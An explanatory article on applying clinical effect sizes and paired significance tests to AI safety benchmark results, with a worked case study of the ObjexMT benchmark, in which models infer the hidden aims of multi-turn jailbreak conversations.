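# Effect sizes from clinical trials in AI safety evaluation: absolute risk reduction, relative risk, Cohen's h and number needed to treat

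## Turning two benchmark scores into event rates

An effect size measures how large a difference is. Medical researchers use absolute risk reduction, relative risk and number needed to treat to compare treatments. Cohen's h, another effect size, comes from the statistics of behavioural research. All four apply to outcomes that either happen or do not, such as death within 90 days, and need only two rates. Tests of AI models produce many such rates, so the same measures can compare two models on the same safety test. Some AI papers now report one or more of these measures.

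### From a test item to a failure rate

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure. A safety benchmark tests for harm using items, which are single questions or problems, such as requests for help with a crime, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, or questions that invite a biased answer. NAAIMES, an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, calls a single attempt at an item a "trial" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Calling it a "run" instead avoids confusion with clinical trials.

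For each benchmark item, the model receives a prompt and writes an answer. A grader, which can be a person, an answer key or a second language model (called an LLM judge), scores the answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The average of these scores is the model's accuracy, and one minus the accuracy is its failure rate. A model that passes 900 of 1,000 items has an accuracy of 90% and a failure rate of 10%. The two figures contain the same information, although a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% tends to sound larger than a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95%.

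Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. On the rest, a mildly rude reply and a usable recipe for a poison can each count as one failure.

Benchmarks that score responses on more than two levels often still report a binary result. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 1 for a refusal. Its main metric is the refusal rate, the share of responses that score 1, so it groups ambiguous responses with harmful ones. Another evaluator could reasonably count 0.5 as a pass and get a lower failure rate from the same responses.

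Evaluators face a similar choice when answers are missing. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether citations are genuine, recorded DeepSeek-R1's verdict as "uncertain" for 21.7% of the items in one test set because of connection errors, not because the model abstained. The failure rate depends on whether evaluators count such items as failures, count them as successes or exclude them from the denominator. Clinical researchers have the same problem with patients who drop out of a trial.

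Accuracy can also mix two kinds of error. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every positive case. Accuracy on a safety benchmark with both dangerous and harmless requests has the same weakness, because it counts complying with a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one equally as errors. For such a benchmark, it makes sense to compute one failure rate over the dangerous requests and another over the harmless ones. A score's name is also little help in finding out how it was computed. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, found that names such as "accuracy" and "safety score" often cover materially different judges, aggregation rules and assumptions about the attacker.

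### The two-by-two table

A clinical trial with a yes-or-no outcome fits into a table with two rows for the groups and two columns for the outcome. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, teaches the table with a comparison of caffeine and decaffeinated drinks:

| | Headache | No headache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 17 | 51 | 68 |
| Decaffeinated | 9 | 55 | 64 |

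The event here is a headache. Dividing the number of events in each row by the row's total gives that group's event rate, or risk, which is 25% with caffeine and 14% without. Every measure discussed here compares two such rates. An event can also be a good outcome, such as a recovery. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, suggest as a rule of thumb that the event should be the less common of the two outcomes. For a model that passes most items, the event would be a failed item.

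Two models that each answer 1,000 items, with accuracies of 90% and 95%, fill the same table:

| | Failure | Success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Other model | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Each benchmark item corresponds to a patient, the choice of model to the treatment, and a failure to the event. The baseline model corresponds to the control group, and its failure rate is the baseline rate. The choice of baseline is a convention, and it is usually the older model or the one already in use.

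A benchmark improves on the trial in one respect, because two models can answer the same items. The patients who drank caffeine and those who did not were different people, and only random assignment makes the groups comparable. The nearest medical design is the crossover trial, which Higgins and colleagues describe as giving every participant every treatment in sequence, so that each acts as their own control. A benchmark also avoids the usual concern that the first treatment is still working when the second begins, provided each model starts every item afresh. However, the two-by-two table omits the pairing, because it shows how many items each model failed but not how many both failed.

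In other respects, benchmarks correspond only loosely to trials. Trial patients have the condition being studied, even if the hospitals that recruit them are not typical, whereas benchmark items are prompts that somebody wrote, generated or selected. A language model generated most of the prompts in AIR 2024, and people then reviewed them. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 186 use fixed, predefined data and 143 test single exchanges, although real users often carry on a conversation. The chance that the next user will meet a failure depends partly on prevalence, meaning how often the tested situation comes up in use, so a 10% failure rate on such a benchmark does not mean the next user has a 10% chance of meeting one. For this reason, Yu and colleagues recommend "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead of "probability", and the advice seems sound.

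It is also somewhat unclear what population the items represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, or performance across all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

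Suppose an evaluator runs 200 items ten times each and obtains 2,000 outcomes. For a claim about similar questions in general, the sample size is 200, because the items correspond to patients in a trial. The repeated runs make the estimate for each item steadier, but they add no new items. Counting all 2,000 outcomes as the sample would be equivalent to a mistake that Higgins and colleagues warn about in fertility research, where a woman may go through several treatment cycles and authors sometimes use the number of cycles as the denominator when they should use the number of women.

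Finally, nobody receives treatment in a benchmark evaluation. A death in a clinical trial is itself the harm that researchers want to prevent, while a benchmark failure is a piece of text or an action in a test environment that stands in for harm that might follow if a real person had asked. On a benchmark, the "number needed to treat" therefore counts test cases per failure avoided.

### Four measures from one pair of scores

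The table below applies each measure to the models with 90% and 95% accuracy. It also includes the accuracy ratio, because some AI papers report it as "relative risk".

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction (ARR) | Baseline failure rate minus the other model's failure rate | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Relative risk (RR) | The other model's failure rate divided by the baseline rate | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 |
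| Accuracy ratio | The other model's accuracy divided by the baseline model's accuracy | 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 |
| Cohen's h | Difference between the two proportions after each becomes 2·arcsin(√p) | 2.69 − 2.50 ≈ 0.19 |
| Number needed to treat (NNT) | 1 / ARR | 1 / 0.05 = 20 |

The better model fails five percentage points less often than the baseline model, which is half as often. It succeeds about 6% more often in relative terms. Replacing the baseline with the better model produces, on average, one more success per 20 items. Cohen's h has no everyday interpretation; it measures the gap on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Medical writers also call the ARR the risk difference and the relative risk the risk ratio. If a change makes failures more common, the reciprocal of the absolute increase is the number needed to harm (NNH).

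### What a significance test adds, and what it leaves out

None of these values depends on the number of items. A gap of five percentage points gives an ARR of 0.05 whether each model answered 40 questions or 40,000, although a gap that size could easily arise by chance on the smaller test. Significance tests and confidence intervals account for this.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a chosen hypothesis were true. For two models, the hypothesis is usually that their true rates are equal. Because the calculation assumes the rates are equal, the p-value is not the probability that they are. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also takes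 every other assumption for granted, including that nobody picked this comparison for publication because its p-value was low.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of gap sizes around the observed gap. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap, provided the assumptions held. The interval also contains the gap sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Many people wrongly take it to mean that the true gap has a 95% chance of lying inside that particular interval.

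The figures below show the effect of the number of items when two models score 80% and 81%. They come from the standard test for two proportions, which assumes that the samples are independent, as they would be if each model had its own set of items.

| Items per model | Gap | 95% confidence interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 points | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 1 point | −0.1 to 2.1 points | 0.07 |
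| 100,000 | 1 point | 0.65 to 1.35 points | 0.00000002 |

With 1,000 items per model, two equally good models would show a gap of at least one percentage point in over half of comparisons. The result becomes significant at roughly 12,000 items per model, and with 100,000 the p-value is below one in ten million. The ARR stays at 0.01, the relative risk at 0.95, h at about 0.025 and the NNT at 100, regardless of the number of items. The larger test provides very strong evidence that there is a gap, and also that the gap is small.

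Conversely, a large effect on a small benchmark can fail to reach significance. If the models with 90% and 95% accuracy had answered only 100 items each, the p-value would be about 0.18, even though one model failed half as often as the other. Greenland and colleagues' list of common misreadings includes both taking significance to indicate an important effect and taking a lack of significance to indicate a small one.

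*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for evaluating software engineering systems built on language models, warns that with a large enough sample a very small difference may become statistically significant, and that significance alone is no evidence of practical importance. The warning is old, but trained people still misread significance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In one study, about 32.5% of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance. In another, 35.2% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a significant result implies an important effect.

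On one of *HALLMARK*'s test sets, the Anthropic models Sonnet and Opus scored 0.907 and 0.889 on F1, a measure that combines missed detections with false alarms. The two-sided p-value was 0.045, just inside the conventional threshold, but Cohen's h was only 0.059, which *HALLMARK* describes as negligible. F1 is not a simple share of items, so h is an awkward fit here, but a gap of under two points is small on any of the scales. A reader told only that the difference was significant might have switched models for very little improvement. On the benchmark's development set, the two models' scores differed by 0.003, with a p-value of 0.74.

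A small difference in event rates can matter a lot if the event is bad enough. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical authors, reproduces the results of a trial comparing two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid. By day 90, 2,459 of 13,415 patients on one drug had died in hospital, against 2,333 of 13,356 on the other. The trial reported a risk ratio of 1.05 and a difference of 0.93 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.054. (The raw counts give 0.86 points; the published figure presumably allows for the trial's clustered design.) The result narrowly missed significance, even with almost 27,000 patients. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 1.88 points, and the upper end would mean nearly two extra deaths per hundred patients. Neither a p-value nor an effect size can settle whether a difference of that kind is tolerable, because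 that depends on what the event is.

Medical journals have dealt with this by asking for several numbers. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomised trials, calls for the result in each group, the estimated effect with its precision and, for binary outcomes, both an absolute and a relative effect size. *SafeLLM4SE* similarly asks AI evaluators to report the difference, its confidence interval, the test, the p-value, the significance level and an effect size. But Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single rate per model with no interval, as AIR 2024 did with a refusal rate of 89%.

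## The ObjexMT benchmark and its table of effect sizes

Few papers report all four measures for a safety benchmark. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports them for five pairs of language models, with enough detail for a reader to check the arithmetic.

### The task and the grading

People who try to get past a model's safeguards often spread a harmful request over several messages, or disguise it, so that no single message states it outright. In ObjexMT, a model reads the transcript of such a conversation and states the user's underlying goal in one sentence, with a confidence rating between 0 and 1. The model does not have to respond to the request or decide whether it is harmful.

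The growing use of LLM judges motivates this task. To decide whether an attack worked, a judge needs to know what the attacker wanted, and has to infer it if nobody supplies it. ObjexMT therefore tests how well a model might serve as a judge, rather than how safely it behaves. A model fails by misstating the attacker's aim, which is less directly connected to real harm than giving a dangerous answer.

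The benchmark contains 2,817 dialogues from three public datasets, which already included a one-sentence statement of each conversation's true aim. Six models from 2025 each gave one answer per dialogue at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a single deterministic answer probably understates the uncertainty in practical use.

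One of the six, gpt-4.1, also served as the judge. It compared each model's sentence with the recorded aim and scored their similarity from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.66 or more counted as correct. The researchers chose this threshold by testing every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that best matched the labels two AI safety experts had agreed on for 300 answers. All four effect sizes depend on this choice, because raising a score from 0.65 to 0.66 changes an answer from a complete failure to a complete success. Kim and colleagues note that relying on a single judge may introduce systematic bias, and gpt-4.1 was also grading its own answers.

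### Accuracies and significance tests

| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2 | 0.612 | 0.594 to 0.630 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.603 | 0.585 to 0.622 |
| deepseek-v3.1 | 0.599 | 0.580 to 0.617 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.542 | 0.523 to 0.560 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.490 | 0.471 to 0.508 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-FP8 | 0.474 | 0.455 to 0.492 |

Even the best model misstated the aim in almost 39% of dialogues.

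Because all six models answered the same dialogues, Kim and colleagues compared them in pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant dialogues, those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If two models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these, so a lopsided split is evidence of a real difference. The researchers also ran a bootstrap, drawing 2,817 dialogues at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the accuracy gap. Doing this 10,000 times shows how much the gap depends on which dialogues were in the benchmark.

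Six models make 15 pairs, and with 15 tests there is a fair chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this with stricter thresholds. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

After the correction, 12 of the 15 gaps were significant. The exceptions were the three gaps among the top three models, so kimi-k2's lead may be due to chance. The smallest significant gap was 1.5 percentage points, between gpt-4.1 and Qwen3. A test for independent samples, which ignores the pairing, would give a p-value of roughly 0.25 for the same two accuracies.

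### The effect sizes

Kim and colleagues then report effect sizes for five pairs that they describe as representative. What they call "relative risk" is the accuracy ratio.

| Better model | Other model | ARR | NNT | Accuracy ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2 | gpt-4.1 | 0.122 | 8.2 | 1.250 | 0.247 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | gpt-4.1 | 0.114 | 8.8 | 1.233 | 0.229 |
| kimi-k2 | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.070 | 14.2 | 1.130 | 0.142 |
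| deepseek-v3.1 | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.057 | 17.6 | 1.105 | 0.115 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-FP8 | 0.129 | 7.7 | 1.272 | 0.260 |

The first row takes four short calculations. The accuracies are 0.612 for kimi-k2 and 0.490 for gpt-4.1, so the failure rates are 0.388 and 0.510.

- ARR: 0.510 − 0.388 = 0.122
- Accuracy ratio: 0.612 / 0.490 ≈ 1.249
- Cohen's h: 2·arcsin(√0.612) − 2·arcsin(√0.490) ≈ 1.797 − 1.551 = 0.246
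- NNT: 1 / 0.122 ≈ 8.2

The ratio and h each differ from the published values by 0.001 because of rounding. If kimi-k2 got 1,724 dialogues right and gpt-4.1 got 1,379, their accuracies round to 0.612 and 0.490, and the unrounded accuracies give all four published figures exactly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the effects are small to small-to-medium but that the practical gains are "non-trivial", with about one extra correct answer for every 8 to 18 dialogues. The same gaps between models look slight when measured by Cohen's h but useful when expressed as an NNT. Neither measure accounts for the value of a correct answer or the cost of running the better model.

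The paper treats an h of about 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium, so the word "small" also slightly overstates the effects in two of the five rows, which fall below 0.2.

The NNT range of 8 to 18 depends on which pairs the table includes. Across all 12 significant pairs, the NNT ranges from about 7 (kimi-k2 against Qwen3) to about 67 (gpt-4.1 against Qwen3). The table has no confidence intervals. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives an interval for the first row's ARR of roughly 9.6 to 14.8 percentage points, or an NNT between about 7 and 10. An interval that accounted for the pairing would probably be narrower.

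### From these dialogues to a deployed judge

The first row means that, under this grading, kimi-k2 correctly stated the aim of about 345 more of these 2,817 dialogues than gpt-4.1 did. This is a net figure, since gpt-4.1 may well have been right on some dialogues where kimi-k2 was wrong.

Kim and colleagues offer the effect sizes as a way to quantify "operational impact", which is a larger claim. That claim requires the gap to be similar on the conversations a deployed judge evaluates, and their breakdown by transcript length suggests that it might not be. The table below gives the ARR and NNT for each quarter of the benchmark, from the shortest transcripts to the longest, calculated from their accuracies.

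| Transcripts | kimi-k2 | gpt-4.1 | ARR | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.406 | 0.223 | 0.183 | 5.5 |
| Second quarter | 0.477 | 0.305 | 0.172 | 5.8 |
| Third quarter | 0.746 | 0.620 | 0.126 | 7.9 |
| Longest quarter | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.008 | 125 |

The overall NNT of 8.2 averages over very different situations. On this evidence, someone who mostly judges long conversations would gain almost nothing by switching from gpt-4.1 to kimi-k2. Accuracy also varied widely among the three source datasets, so a different mix could have changed the figure. Every dialogue in the benchmark has a harmful aim to find, which is not true of ordinary use.

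A judge could recognise that a conversation is harmful while misdescribing what the user wanted, or identify the user's aim correctly and then misjudge the reply. Kim and colleagues treat classifying harm as a separate task and do not score it here, so a developer cannot use the table to estimate how many wrong verdicts a better model would prevent.

The paper's practical advice makes the accuracy gap even less relevant. ObjexMT recommends telling the judge the aim where possible, in which case the skill that the benchmark measures hardly matters, and otherwise acting only on the judge's high-confidence answers. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, claude-sonnet-4 was wrong 14.9% of the time and kimi-k2 29.4%, although their overall accuracies were less than one percentage point apart. A developer who followed this advice might sensibly prefer claude-sonnet-4, a choice that an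 effect size for overall accuracy would not support.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues limit their claims to the six models and 2,817 dialogues, and warn against generalising from overall accuracy to safety more broadly. These cautions are a better guide to interpreting the NNT.

### How common such reporting is

Most benchmark papers report much less than this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed seem similar.

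The absolute difference is the easiest of the four measures to find, although it often goes by another name. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gives models the same 100 prompts in English and in Somali and subtracts one refusal rate from the other. It reports this "refusal gap" with a paired bootstrap interval and McNemar's test, which is a sound way to present an absolute difference. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) uses the clinical term and calculates absolute risk reductions from rates of unsafe answers. It also reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event (its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen) rather than its probability.

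Cohen's h has a longer history in this field. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues proposed it in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) to measure how far a model's score changes when someone rewords a question or adds typing errors. The usual measure at the time divided the drop in score by the original score, which treats rises and falls very differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a "drop" of −700%. Cohen's h has a size of about 1.57 in both directions. It also works when a score rises from zero, where the older measure is undefined.

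Some of the same researchers later built software that reports an effect size with every p-value. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, use h for right-or-wrong scores from independent samples. When the systems answer the same items, they use a version of Cohen's d that divides the average item-by-item difference by the standard deviation of those differences. The ObjexMT models were scored on the same dialogues, so under that rule their comparisons would not have used h, which is calculated only from the two overall accuracies and does not reflect which dialogues each model got right.

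Several papers from 2026 use h for other purposes. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will produce fallacious arguments, uses it to compare one model's refusal rates under different framings of a request. These values range from 0 to 1.92, so changing the framing sometimes had a far larger effect than switching models did in ObjexMT. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether models can control their own internal representations, defines a standard error and confidence interval for h, which would have been useful in the ObjexMT table.

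*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) uses h to decide how many conversations to test. The study compares models with and without an added safety layer and takes an h of 0.20 as the smallest clinically meaningful effect. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 197 conversations containing risk for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Two of the five ObjexMT gaps fall below 0.20, though a threshold chosen for mental health support may not suit a test of LLM judges.

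The number needed to treat and the number needed to harm (NNH) are much harder to find in AI safety. The closest parallel to ObjexMT is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), written by a physician. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both alone and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that wraps a model in extra steps). It draws on 60,112 scored answers and reports an odds ratio, an absolute difference and an NNH for each scaffold.

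Two of the scaffolds lowered the share of safe answers by about 0.8 percentage points, with NNHs of 133 and 119. Both effects were statistically significant, but they fell within the ±2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter in practice. ObjexMT has no such margin, so readers have to decide whether one extra correct answer in 18 dialogues is enough to matter.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model work on each separately and then combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, for an NNH of 14. The failure rate therefore rose from 24.1% to 31.4%, which works out to a relative risk of about 1.30 and an h of about 0.16.

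Gringras interprets the reciprocal more carefully than Kim and colleagues, describing the result as one additional unsafe response per 14 queries "for this mix of benchmarks". The mix matters because the NNH was 5 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 12 on BBQ, a test of social bias, while map-reduce did not lower safety on the other two benchmarks. Splitting up the questions also usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts that the model worked on, which may account for some of the measured harm without any change in the models' safety. An NNH of 14 would therefore be a poor forecast for a similar scaffold handling open-ended requests.

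## Absolute risk reduction on a shared set of test items

An evaluator needs the absolute risk reduction (ARR) to estimate how many failures a change of model would prevent. Cochrane's handbook explains that multiplying a risk by a number of people gives the expected number of events among them. Likewise, multiplying the ARR by the number of comparable cases gives the expected number of failures avoided. If the baseline model fails 10% of the time and the other model 5%, 10,000 comparable cases would produce about 1,000 failures with the first and 500 with the second. Neither the relative risk nor Cohen's h gives the number of failures avoided unless the reader also knows the baseline rate.

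Counting successes instead of failures changes only the sign of the ARR, so the ARR equals the accuracy gap. The ARR is also defined when a model never fails, whereas a ratio with zero in the denominator is not.

### What the subtraction hides

Falls in the failure rate from 50% to 49% and from 1% to 0% have the same ARR, 0.01. Each prevents ten failures per 1,000 cases, but 490 failures remain after the first and none after the second. Someone deciding whether to let a model handle dangerous requests would probably care a great deal about that difference. (A model with no failures in 1,000 items could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.) Cochrane makes the same point with rises from 58% to 60% and from 1% to 3%, and advises readers to keep the underlying risk in view. Printing both failure rates beside the ARR does this.

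An ARR also generalizes poorly to easier or harder cases. If a trial finds a reduction of ten percentage points, subtracting it from the risk of patients who start at 7% gives an impossible risk of −3%. A model can't eliminate more failures than the baseline model has, so a large ARR from a deliberately difficult benchmark will shrink on items where the baseline rarely fails.

### Pairing the answers

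The two models' accuracies are enough to calculate the ARR but not its uncertainty. When both models answer the same items, the uncertainty also depends on how often they fail on the same ones. The table below uses invented counts for a benchmark of 1,000 items.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model right | 870 | 50 | 920 |
| Better model wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |
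| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Call the 50 items that only the better model gets right b, and the 30 that only the baseline gets right c. These are the discordant items. Now score each item +1 if it belongs to b, −1 if it belongs to c, and 0 if the models had the same result. The average of these scores is the ARR:

ARR = (b − c)/N = (50 − 30)/1,000 = 0.02

The squared scores average (b + c)/N, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/N − (b − c)²/N². Dividing by N and taking the square root gives the standard error, which measures how much the ARR would typically vary from one sample of items to another:

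SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(80 − 0.4) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0089

The 95% confidence interval is the ARR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.25 to 3.75 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis wherever practicable.

The unpaired formula, which treats the two accuracies as independent, gives a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08/1,000), or about 0.0128, and an interval from −0.5 to 4.5 points. That interval includes zero, so an evaluator who ignored the pairing would report no significant difference.

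Pairing helps because models tend to get the same items wrong, and subtracting the scores item by item removes that shared difficulty. The benefit varies a lot. In each row below, the two models score 90% and 92% on 1,000 items.

| b | c | Both right | Both wrong | ARR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 900 | 80 | 2 points | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 50 | 30 | 870 | 50 | 2 points | 0.25 to 3.75 |
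| 92 | 72 | 828 | 8 | 2 points | −0.5 to 4.5 |

In the last row the models' errors are unrelated, and the paired formula gives the same interval as the unpaired one.

A reader who has only the two accuracies can't tell which row applies, so Miller encourages authors to publish the paired standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. Where they haven't, a reader can roughly estimate the paired standard error from one model's accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/N). For the invented counts, this formula gives 0.0095 with the baseline's accuracy, and the true value is 0.0089. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for refusals and other safety outcomes.

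The ARR between kimi-k2 and gpt-4.1 in ObjexMT was 12.2 points. The rule suggests an interval of roughly 10.4 to 14.1 points, compared with 9.6 to 14.8 from the unpaired formula.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used for ObjexMT, treats each discordant item as a coin toss between the two models. The usual version calculates

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and compares the result with a normal distribution. For the invented counts, z is 20/√80, or 2.24, and the p-value is 0.025.

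McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two results differ. If those items split 50 to 30, the p-value is 0.025 whether the benchmark has 1,000 items or 10,000, but the ARR is 2 percentage points with 1,000 items and 0.2 with 10,000.

Pairing also explains how ObjexMT's 1.5-point gap between gpt-4.1 and Qwen3 could be significant. For so small a gap to pass the corrected threshold, the two models can have differed on at most about 300 of the 2,817 dialogues. If their errors were unrelated, they would have differed on about 1,400. The models must have erred on the same dialogues unusually often, since even Wang's rule of thumb would give a p-value of about 0.1.

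A small benchmark may have too few discordant items to produce a statistically significant result. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle authorisation, uses McNemar's test on 45 paired scenarios per comparison. If only five of these are discordant, even a 5–0 split is not significant (p = 0.06). A 6–0 split is significant (p = 0.03), but it corresponds to an ARR of 13 points. With 20 discordant scenarios, the split must be at least 15–5, an ARR of 22 points. *SudoBench* describes its sample as small in absolute terms but adequate for the effects behind its main claims. That is reasonable as long as nobody interprets its non-significant results as evidence that two systems are equally safe.

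Those p-values come from the exact version of the test, which uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal approximation. The choice of version can decide whether a borderline result is significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses a study of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. After a further course of therapy, 16 patients gained a complete response and 6 lost one. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053.

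Fagerland and colleagues then compared five versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The exact test was much too conservative, with an average false alarm rate of about 2% when the nominal rate was 5%. The usual formula's false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but was never higher than 5.4%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it gives a p-value of 0.035 for the myeloma patients.

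### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies paired methods to two public leaderboards that release results for individual questions. The leaderboards cover knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same for any right-or-wrong score.

Kotawala's main tool is the resolution ratio, q = N/N\*. Here N is the number of items in the benchmark, and N\* is the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one at the 0.05 level:

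N\* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/ARR)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the +1, 0 and −1 scores. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance. If the true gap were only just large enough to reach that threshold, a repeat of the study with new items would be significant about half the time, and the additional 0.84 raises this to 80%. For the invented counts, N\* is about 1,560 and q is 0.64. The benchmark of 1,000 items found a significant gap, but it is too small to detect gaps of that size reliably.

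Kotawala calls a gap "resolved" if q is at least 1, which is equivalent to a z of at least 2.80, or a p-value of at most about 0.005. An unresolved gap may therefore still be significant by the ordinary standard. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, q adds no information to the p-value.

The first analysis compared five open-weight models on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, making 40 pairs. Eleven were unresolved, and the size of the gap was a good guide to which:

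| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

A correction for making 40 comparisons at once raised the total to 14.

The paired method needed far fewer items than the unpaired formula, by a median factor of 2.15. For the middle half of the pairs, the factor was between 1.60 and 2.75. Wang's rule of thumb implies a factor of about two, so the two studies agree well. Kotawala also checked the required sample sizes by drawing repeated samples of N\* items for three pairs, and the test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of them. (A common shortcut using Cohen's h gives only about half the correct N\*.)

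One of the unresolved pairs, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, was compared on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Gemma-7B scored 0.46 percentage points higher. The discordant items split 295 to 249, which gives a p-value of 0.049 with McNemar's usual formula and 0.054 with the exact test. The resolution ratio was about one half.

The second analysis covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were unresolved. The number of items needed to resolve a gap depends heavily on how often the two models agree, as two of the resolved gaps show. Reflection-70B led Arcee-Blitz by 1.88 points, with 3,134 discordant questions, and resolving that gap takes about 5,800 items. The models calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo were 1.73 points apart but had only 360 discordant questions, so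 778 items are enough.

If the baseline model fails 10% of the items on a safety benchmark and Wang's rule holds, detecting an ARR of five percentage points takes about 280 items, two points about 1,800 and one point about 7,100.

### Clustered items and repeated runs

The calculations so far assume that each item is drawn independently from a larger pool. Often, items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, one question in many languages, or one harmful request phrased a dozen ways. A model that handles one item in a group is likely to handle the others, so each extra item from that group adds less information than an unrelated item would. Treating grouped items as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

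The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times larger. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times larger, and on RACE-H it was only 1.10 times larger.

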